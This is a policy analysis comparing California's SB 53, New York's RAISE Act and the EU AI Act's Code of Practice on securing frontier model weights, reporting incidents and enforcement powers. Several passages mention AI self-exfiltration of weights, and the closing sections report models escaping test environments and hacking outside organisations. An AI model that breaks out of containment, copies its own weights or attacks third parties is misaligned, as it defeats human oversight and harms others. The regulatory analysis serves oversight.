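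| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must a developer report weight theft that injures nobody? | No | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | Narrow: the office can accept equivalent federal reporting rules | General rulemaking authority for the new office |
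| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Both states give developers 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the Department of Financial Services may share incident reports with others.

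The new office may matter more than the deadline. Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the office's rulemaking authority among the act's provisions. The office might be able to use rules to specify what a description of weight security must contain, such as the attackers the developer aims to stop and every type of site that holds a copy of the weights. How far this power goes will remain uncertain until the office uses it. The office presumably couldn't add weight theft to a definition that the legislature had deliberately narrowed.

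The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic institutions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Neither limit is likely to exclude a large commercial developer, which will have customers in the state. Private citizens can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher.

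Earlier versions of the New York bill would also have required yearly audits by an outside party. The final act doesn't, but Illinois will require an audit from 2028.

### Getting behind a statement

Under SB 53, California officials mostly read what developers send them. The act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General a right to enter a data centre, question engineers or test a security control. To do any of these, the state has to rely on more general legal powers.

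California's Attorney General can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before filing a lawsuit. The office served one on OpenAI on September 29, 2026, in an investigation it had announced the month before, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office used the subpoena to request more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

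If the Attorney General sues, the state can use court discovery to get more evidence. It can demand internal records, question employees under oath and ask to have its own experts inspect or test systems. For the two-approval rule, the state could obtain the access logs, the unredacted framework and testimony from the administrator who knows about the second cluster. That evidence is probably enough to test a claim about a single control, if the state has people who can interpret the logs.

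These powers are strong, but investigators usually use them only after something has gone wrong in public. The Attorney General opened the OpenAI investigation after a well-publicised incident. In the silent theft, an investigator would have no reason to send a subpoena unless an employee came forward. Routine checks would catch more, and California took a step towards them in September 2026, when Newsom signed a law under which the state will certify independent verification organisations (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

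New York's Attorney General can also subpoena companies when investigating persistent fraud or illegality. The Department of Financial Services sends examiners into the banks it supervises, but it doesn't license AI developers, and the RAISE Act doesn't appear to give the new office a similar right to examine them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's duty to comply began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. The group said a High rating required additional safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or undermining oversight, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The allegation did not concern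 weight security.

OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that had both High cybersecurity capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model.

There appears to be no public finding on whether developers are complying with SB 53. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A subpoena followed in September, but it is part of an investigation into other incidents.

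The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI without inside access because both the promise and the safety report were public. But it could not show from outside whether the model was capable of long independent work, and OpenAI's defence depended on that. It also had no say over OpenAI's clarification of the promise, which came out with the model. The duty to comply is fairly weak if a developer can settle what an ambiguous promise means in its own favour on the day it has to keep it. An investigator would also have to decide whether such a clarification counts as a material modification, which the developer must publish and justify.

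A similar complaint about weight security would be harder to bring. Safety reports describe a model's test results in some detail, so an outsider can compare those results with the framework. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new model, which must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework, but the developer can leave out where the weights are stored and who can copy them.

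### Was disclosure the right place to start?

California chose disclosure after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers' safety practices, according to Mission Local. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". In SB 53, the legislature found that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

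*Trust but Verify* makes the fullest case for this choice. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which regulators who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait leave people exposed. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws while companies, which have most of the expertise, work out the practices. One coauthor has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so they aren't entirely detached from the outcome. But the group doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient, and wants California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

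Critics think California lost time by not enacting SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin working out mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, argued that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before deciding how to respond.

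An audit law in 2024 would have been hard to put into practice, since developers had no standard external audit to undergo even in 2026. Supporters could reply that such standards usually develop because a law requires audits, and that the two years would have been useful for developing one.

The argument that disclosure produces evidence is weaker for weight security than for other risks. If a model behaves badly after launch, users and researchers may notice and can compare what they see with the developer's statements. They have no similar way to notice a stolen copy, and the incident rules in both states exclude most of the thefts from which legislators could learn whether published practices work. Lowering the reporting threshold, with reports kept confidential, would give legislators more evidence without requiring developers to publish anything new about their defences.

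### Federal preemption

Congress could override both state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law if Congress intended to displace the state law or if the two conflict. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

So far Congress hasn't overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026.

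The administration has since moved towards favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting in late September at which the heads of leading AI companies endorsed this approach. A voluntary framework adds to developers' commitments but doesn't remove their duties under state law, and a company can comply with both.

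Federal contracts may limit SB 53 before any preemption statute does. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a defence agency that wanted to keep the location of a model's weights secret could require that in the contract. The act also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would still violate California law.

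## What the EU Code of Practice asks signatories to promise on security

Unlike the California and New York laws, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum standard for security, though a vague one. Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The act doesn't define "adequate", so the Code of Practice is the main guide to what providers must do.

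The act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

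*Recital 115*, in the act's preamble, gives some hints about what counts as adequate security. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers providers should consider, and mentions securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights. A recital helps courts interpret the act but imposes no duty of its own.

### What signing changes

Providers don't have to sign the Code. Article 55 lets them rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. Article 55 uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for harmonised standards, although CSET used it to describe the benefit of signing the Code. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still reject a signatory's case.

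Signatories can also expect lighter supervision. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. A provider that hasn't signed must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures, including those on security. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

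The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) reported Meta's view that the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still comply with Article 55 by other means.

Developers can sign the Code before the protections are in place. In its FAQ, the Commission gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might take time, and said it would treat signatories still implementing them as acting in good faith. It set no deadline. This leniency was reasonable in August 2025, when the duties took effect about three weeks after the Code came out. It is harder to justify now that the Commission can enforce those duties, a power it has had since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's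 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, but it will have to invite signatories to sign any new version.

### The Security Goal

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories, under Commitment 6, to protect a model throughout its life well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft acceptable. This duty lasts until they publish the model's weights for download or securely delete them. The Code therefore clearly covers the weights behind a commercial chatbot, which California's word "unreleased" leaves in doubt.

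The commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. The exemption also covers more models whenever someone releases a stronger downloadable one, so a provider could lawfully drop protections it needed a year earlier.

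Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. Under the Code's glossary, a list after "including" is a minimum, so a signatory can't leave out any of the three.

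The glossary also describes an outside non-state attacker as a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. Apart from the currency, these figures match RAND's description of the outside attackers at SL3.

The Code's definition of insiders sets no upper limit on their skill or money. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems, as well as accidental leaks. A signatory would have trouble writing Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of sophisticated and state-backed insiders into a Security Goal, because nothing in the definition supports it.

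### Must a signatory aim to stop state-level attackers?

The Code does not explicitly require signatories to plan for state-level attackers. Any such duty would have to come from the phrase "other expected threat actors", so it depends on which attackers the signatory expects.

There is a good argument that the leading developers must include states among the threats in their security goals. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to claim that it expects no foreign intelligence service to try to steal it. Measure 6.1 ties the security goal to the models' capabilities, which would attract such a service. The Code's measures are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, to assess and reduce systemic risk.

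The argument against is that the drafters removed a duty about state attackers. Their third draft required signatories to work towards RAND's SL4 if they could reasonably foresee attacks from leading state services. The final text has no such requirement, and the only outside attackers it defines are non-state ones.

The first argument seems stronger for the few companies at the frontier, but a signatory could satisfy it with little effort by naming states in its goal and limiting them to, say, operations that cost no more than a criminal group's. Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement protections that meet the goal, so a company that names a strong attacker has more work to do and more chances to get something wrong. The AI Office would have to challenge the choice of attacker before it could usefully check the protections.

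State-backed insiders are a partial exception. The Code's definition of an insider includes humans with access to sensitive resources, so it covers an engineer bribed by a foreign service, whatever the signatory decides about attacks from outside.

### The measures in the appendix

Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one measure for each objective. A signatory may replace a measure, for example because its systems work differently, but the replacement must achieve the same objective and the signatory must justify it to the AI Office.

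| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | One default measure | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security (4.1) | 4 | Multi-factor authentication | Try to log in with only a password |
| Stored weights (4.2) | 6 | A secure registry of every device and location that stores weights | Search for copies that are missing from the registry |
| Interfaces to the weights (4.3) | 4 | A check, at least every six months, of which people and software may access the weights | Compare the last two checks with the current access list |
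| Insiders (4.4) | 4 | Background checks on staff and contractors who could read or alter the weights | Match the access list against the background-check files |
| Assurance (4.5) | 7 | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the system | Read the testers' reports and retest the flaws they found |

The registry is probably the most useful item for a regulator. Under the Code, the developer in the earlier example would need a record of the forgotten copy on its second cluster. If an assessor found the copy and the registry didn't list it, the developer would have failed to implement a specific measure, and the assessor could establish that without estimating how strong an attacker the developer could resist.

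The Code asks signatories to encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its data when the power goes off. It also asks them to limit how much data an interface to the weights can send out, which makes it slower to steal a model through that interface.

Other measures are less specific. Signatories should limit the number of people who can reach the weights through less protected interfaces, but the Code sets no maximum. They should encrypt weights "always" but also "as appropriate", so an assessor can't be sure whether one unencrypted copy is a breach. The appendix does not mention approval by several people, so a signatory could implement every default measure and still let one administrator copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

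Compliance is harder to check when a signatory replaces a default measure with another method. An assessor can find out fairly quickly whether a registry exists, but has to judge whether a substitute is effective enough to give the same "accountability over all copies". The flexibility is still worth having because a rigid list would go out of date, but it works only if the AI Office has staff who can judge the substitutes. Signatories may also phase in the protections as their models become more capable, so a signatory that lacks a measure hasn't necessarily broken its promise.

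### When the Code requires an outside review

The Code's requirement for outside security reviews is weak. Appendix 4.5 sets an objective of independently validating the protections "if internal expertise is inadequate". The default measure is regular reviews by an independent outside party "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The Code sets no interval and doesn't specify what a review must cover.

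A large developer with a respected security team could argue that its own expertise is enough and that it needs no outside review. But even an excellent internal team is not independent. It may hesitate to report that a product launch left the weights exposed, and its report would still come from the company itself. RAND, by comparison, made outside reviews mandatory from SL2.

The Code is much stricter about outside tests of what a model can do than about outside security reviews. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. If they use no outside evaluator, they must explain why to the AI Office. The Code doesn't require a similar explanation if they have no outside security review.

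When a review does take place, the reviewer must be financially and operationally independent of the signatory and free to reach its own conclusions. The signatory must give the AI Office any available report, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A signatory that agreed by contract to keep a reviewer's findings secret might therefore have grounds for withholding them.

### What changed from the third draft

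The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, required protections that met "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and were consistent with technical standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The drafters adopted RAND's security levels after complaints that the second draft prescribed specific tools.

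The final text removed SL3 as a requirement but kept a description of an outside attacker of nearly the same size. This makes the promise clearer in one way, because a Security Goal has to be about attackers, whereas a claim to meet SL3 can be about a list of measures. The final text also turned many of the draft's "illustrative examples" into defaults that a signatory must implement or replace, which makes it easier to check whether individual measures exist.

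The change makes developers harder to compare. With SL3 as a shared minimum and SL4 above it, the AI Office could have asked every signatory which level it had reached. Now each company describes stronger attackers in its own words. The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office how far their protections align with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report, but lets them choose which to use. Losing a shared scale matters most for state-level attackers, because the Code doesn't define them.

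The final commitment is also narrower than the draft, which protected "associated assets" such as training code, training data and algorithmic insights. These could help a thief build a rival model without the original weights. The final appendix concentrates on the weights, although Recital 115 also mentions algorithms and data sets.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public can read

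Signatories must give the AI Office two main documents. One is the framework, which describes in general terms how the company manages systemic risk. The company must send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework its final approval.

The other is a Model Report, which contains most of the security detail. It must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure the signatory has implemented, explain how these measures meet the goal and justify any replacements for the defaults. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Article 55 obliges the Commission to treat the information as confidential, so a developer can't refuse to describe its defences simply because the description could help an attacker.

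The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late and send a shorter one in the meantime. The shorter report doesn't have to include the security description, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office learns how the company protects it.

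The AI Office waits longer for a Model Report when a developer keeps a model for internal use, because the Code ties the report to a market launch. Commitment 6 applies throughout development, but until launch the Office may have only the developer's general framework unless it asks for more. Signatories must keep records of their measures and key decisions for such requests.

The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. CSET criticised this rule because it limits outside scrutiny. The third draft had called for any public version to describe security measures in as much detail as possible without weakening them.

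The Code requires a published Model Report summary to include a high-level description of security measures, but doesn't expressly require that summary or a framework summary to state the Security Goal. OpenAI's failure to name an outside attacker in its public framework is therefore compatible with the Code, and doesn't show that the company has no Security Goal. Naming the class of attacker would reveal little that a spy could use, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit it.

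### Reporting a theft

The Code comes much closer than either state law to requiring developers to report a silent theft. Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to the weights as well as copying.

In the earlier example of a foreign service that copied a model without hurting anyone, the developer would have five days from finding the traces to tell the AI Office what it knew about the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its own response. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day period. The developer would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

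A developer that did not want to report the theft of a model could make two arguments. First, the measure applies when the "involvement" of a model leads to a breach, which describes a model's escape better than its theft. Second, the AI Act, whose definitions override the Code's, defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

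Neither argument is very convincing. The glossary includes exfiltration by "an unauthorised actor", and the Code gives cybersecurity breaches their own deadline, separate from those for death and damage to property. A separate deadline would have little purpose if a breach counted only after it had caused one of those harms. Still, the uncertainty gives a company's lawyers grounds to argue that a breach need not be reported, in the five days when that decision matters most. Meta and other non-signatories have more room to argue, because Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't mention stolen weights.

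## What the EU AI Office can demand and inspect

Signatories of the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office which attackers they aim to stop and how they protect their models. The Office's powers to check those reports come from the AI Act, so they also cover companies that refused to sign. The powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The act assigns some of these powers to the Office and others to the European Commission, which acts through the Office.

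The AI Office's powers do not yet cover some models. Providers generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models launched before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### Documents and answers

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the act requires providers to keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. For the security of model weights, that could include access logs, contracts with cloud companies and outside testers' reports. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for the reply.

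The Office usually starts less formally. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking isn't enough. Engineers may explain more in a meeting than lawyers would in a letter. But the fines for misleading information apply most clearly to formal requests, so a careless answer in a meeting carries less legal risk.

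The AI Office can use Article 91 to request information about every part of a company's security, including guards and staff vetting, because all of it falls under the security duty in Article 55. But the Office receives only what the company writes down or retrieves, so an official reading an access log relies on the company to have kept a complete log and sent the right one.

### Evaluating a model

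Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do so to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other software query a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

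The European Commission set out the detailed procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. Under the regulation, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose technical limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

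When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. A security firm that recently tested OpenAI's defences might therefore face questions about its independence even if the Commission wanted it to evaluate Anthropic. The Commission must also consider how well the expert protects information, and the provider being evaluated can object to the choice of expert, giving reasons.

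The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access. When experts test what a model can do, this prevents the provider from learning the test questions through its logs. But developers also use logs to detect theft, and without them an attacker who took over an evaluator's account would be harder to notice. The rule applies only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the Office could let the provider keep logging access to the model's weights.

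### Orders and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representatives. Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, so its wording leaves a gap on security.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 93 sets no similar condition for that. Read literally, the Commission could seek a recall of a poorly protected model without an evaluation, but would need one before asking the company for a smaller change, such as adding a second approver.

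A company would probably offer to fix the problem first. If it does so during a formal dialogue with the Office, the Commission can make the offer binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases that companies settle without a finding that they broke the law.

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the same maximum applies to giving misleading answers, refusing access and ignoring requests for measures. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but the official text doesn't include it. A provider therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by blocking an evaluation that might expose weak security.

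### Does "the model" include the building around it?

Whether the Office can inspect weight security directly depends on how far the power to evaluate a model extends.

The narrow reading relies on the wording of Article 92, which covers evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and access to that model. An API and source code let an expert study how a model behaves and how engineers built it, but not whether an unauthorized person could enter the server room. The article deals with a provider's internal safeguards and procedures separately, as topics for a dialogue before any request for access. The fine for refusing access also applies only to access to the model.

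The wide reading is based on the purpose of an evaluation. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the act, which requires the provider to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. An evaluator who could only query the model could not check that protection. The procedural rules also support the wide reading, because they list hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* described the draft rules as granting a power to inspect source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

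The wide reading seems stronger for networks and software. The procedural rules are binding unless a court annuls them. A provider could still challenge them on the ground that an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the AI Act does.

The Office can only partly check staff practices. An expert with an administrator's account could test whether one person can bypass the two-approval rule, but neither the act nor the procedural rules let the expert require an engineer to give an interview. The Office would have to send the company written questions instead.

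The argument that the AI Office can enter a company's buildings is weak. "Access to the infrastructure" could mean a visit to a data centre, but it could also mean a remote login. A power of entry normally comes with rules on who may enter, what they may examine and what happens if the company refuses. The procedural rules are detailed enough to specify the font size of a company's written defence, but they include no rules on entry.

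Even the wide reading leaves two gaps. A research cluster that stores an old copy of the weights but never runs the model may not count as infrastructure that hosts it. Many weights are also stored in data centres owned by cloud companies, but Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission make demands only of the model's provider. If the cloud company isn't also the provider, the Office has to go through the developer to get the cloud company's records or cooperation.

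### Inspection powers in other EU laws

EU lawmakers have written inspection powers into other laws. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for competition cases, lets Commission officials enter a company's premises. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, does the same for very large platforms and search engines. The table compares these laws with the AI Act's rules for models.

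| Express power | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Question staff during an inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order technical access | Business records on any medium | Databases and algorithms | Model, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |

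The Digital Services Act, adopted two years before the AI Act and also enforced by the Commission, lets inspectors enter a company's premises, bring outside experts and require explanations of its computer systems. The AI Act has no equivalent article, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend the Commission to enter AI developers' buildings.

The AI Act has a route to on-site inspection for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that companies build on models. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* reproduces the wording from before the act's 2026 amendments. That wording gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under EU product law, these powers include unannounced inspections. However, the security duty in Article 55 concerns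 models, so the Office would struggle to justify using a product inspection to look for copies of weights.

An express power of entry would also help less than the table suggests, because EU officials can't force entry to data centres in the United States, where the leading American developers keep much of their infrastructure. Remote access works across borders, and the Commission can fine any provider that sells in the EU for refusing it, wherever the provider is based. For checking software controls, an administrator's account in Brussels may be more useful than a visit, but an expert couldn't use it to check physical security, such as whether the server room is locked.

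### Keeping the evidence secret

The Office's files would be valuable to a spy because they describe the defences of several leading developers in one place. To limit this risk, *Article 78* allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The procedural rules apply these duties to appointed experts too.

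The phrase "strictly necessary" gives a provider grounds to object to broad requests. The Office could probably justify a request for one month of access records for one model, but would have more trouble justifying one for a map of every site the company uses.

The procedural rules give the information less protection in transit. Companies must normally send documents electronically, and may use registered mail only if electronic delivery is impossible or exceedingly difficult. The rules don't let a company require that documents be read on its premises, an option Illinois will give developers. The Office could reduce the risk by having an expert view the most sensitive records through an Article 92 evaluation and report only the findings, keeping the records out of the Commission's systems.

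In a case that may lead to a fine, the Commission must also show its evidence to the accused company. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, including material supplied by others, under a confidentiality agreement. If a cloud company had told the Office about weak points in its data centres, an accused customer's outside experts might therefore read the details. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases if disclosure would do more harm than good.

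### Following one claim through the process

Suppose a signatory states in its Model Report that nobody can copy its newest model's weights without a second person's approval and that its registry lists every copy. But the registry omits an old copy on a second cluster that requires only a password to access.

When the report arrives, the Office can check whether it is complete and consistent. For instance, it can ask whether the approval rule binds contractors. At this stage, it has to trust the provider about everything else.

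The Office could then send an Article 91 request for the registry, the approval records for a month it chooses, and the company's bills for computing and storage. The bills are useful because the company didn't write them to satisfy a regulator. If the company pays every month for a cluster that doesn't appear in the registry, the Office can ask about that cluster. But the company still selects the documents, and a cluster in its own building might not produce a separate bill.

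If the records conflict, the Office has a good argument that the information is insufficient and an evaluation is necessary. After the Office consults the Board, the Commission appoints an expert and specifies the access it wants. The expert uses an administrator's account to try to copy a dummy file after getting only one approval, then searches the company's storage for files large enough to hold the model's weights.

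This is the first time anyone outside the company has examined the evidence directly. The expert still depends on the company for the account and for a map of the network, and would miss a cluster with no connection to the systems on the map. An insider could reveal such a cluster. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a confidential tool through which people who work with providers can report violations. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about breaches of the security duty, according to *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026).

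If the expert found the copy, the Commission would open proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings. The company would have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The Commission would also have to choose what to accuse the company of. The missing registry entry falls short of the Code, but the Code is voluntary. So to fine the company for poor security, the Commission would have to prove that the company's protection fell below the "adequate" level that Article 55 requires but does not define. It would be easier to show that the company had sent an incomplete registry in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is the same, and the Commission would only have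 to prove the omission and that it was at least negligent. A precise written question may therefore be the Office's best tool even when it suspects a technical failure.

If the company instead commits to deleting the copy and tightening its controls, the Commission can make the commitment binding and end the case. The Commission would then have to trust the company to comply, unless the commitment includes repeated outside checks.

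### How the maximum penalties compare

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of that developer's revenue, so California would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the same total.

The comparison overstates the practical difference, because Article 101 requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the company made under the Code. The fine for a forgotten copy that nobody stole would probably be far below the maximum, though even one-hundredth of the maximum would be $15 million.

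### What the Office has done since August

The Office's first formal requests covered model theft. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent them on August 24 under the title "Simple request for information", with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know about cybersecurity, the protection of physical infrastructure, and how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that she didn't name the companies, and that some providers received no such request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

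These requests began as general supervision but soon focused on incidents. During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into outside organisations. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of recalling models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

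According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that in its first requests the Office had asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This is also relevant to weight security, since a model that can leave its test environment might be able to take its weights with it.

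In November the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had answered by November 25. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the spokesman declined to publish the number of incidents.

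Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had found no infringement and fined neither company.

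The Office has therefore been quick to ask about security, but it has not publicly used Article 92 to check an answer. Before the Office had enforcement powers, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company agreed to share in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy groups and others argue that the act's most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

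A proceeding against OpenAI or Anthropic would also test how early the act starts to apply to a model. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption clearly covers the incidents. An unnamed Commission official countered that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and pointed out that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked, has customers there.

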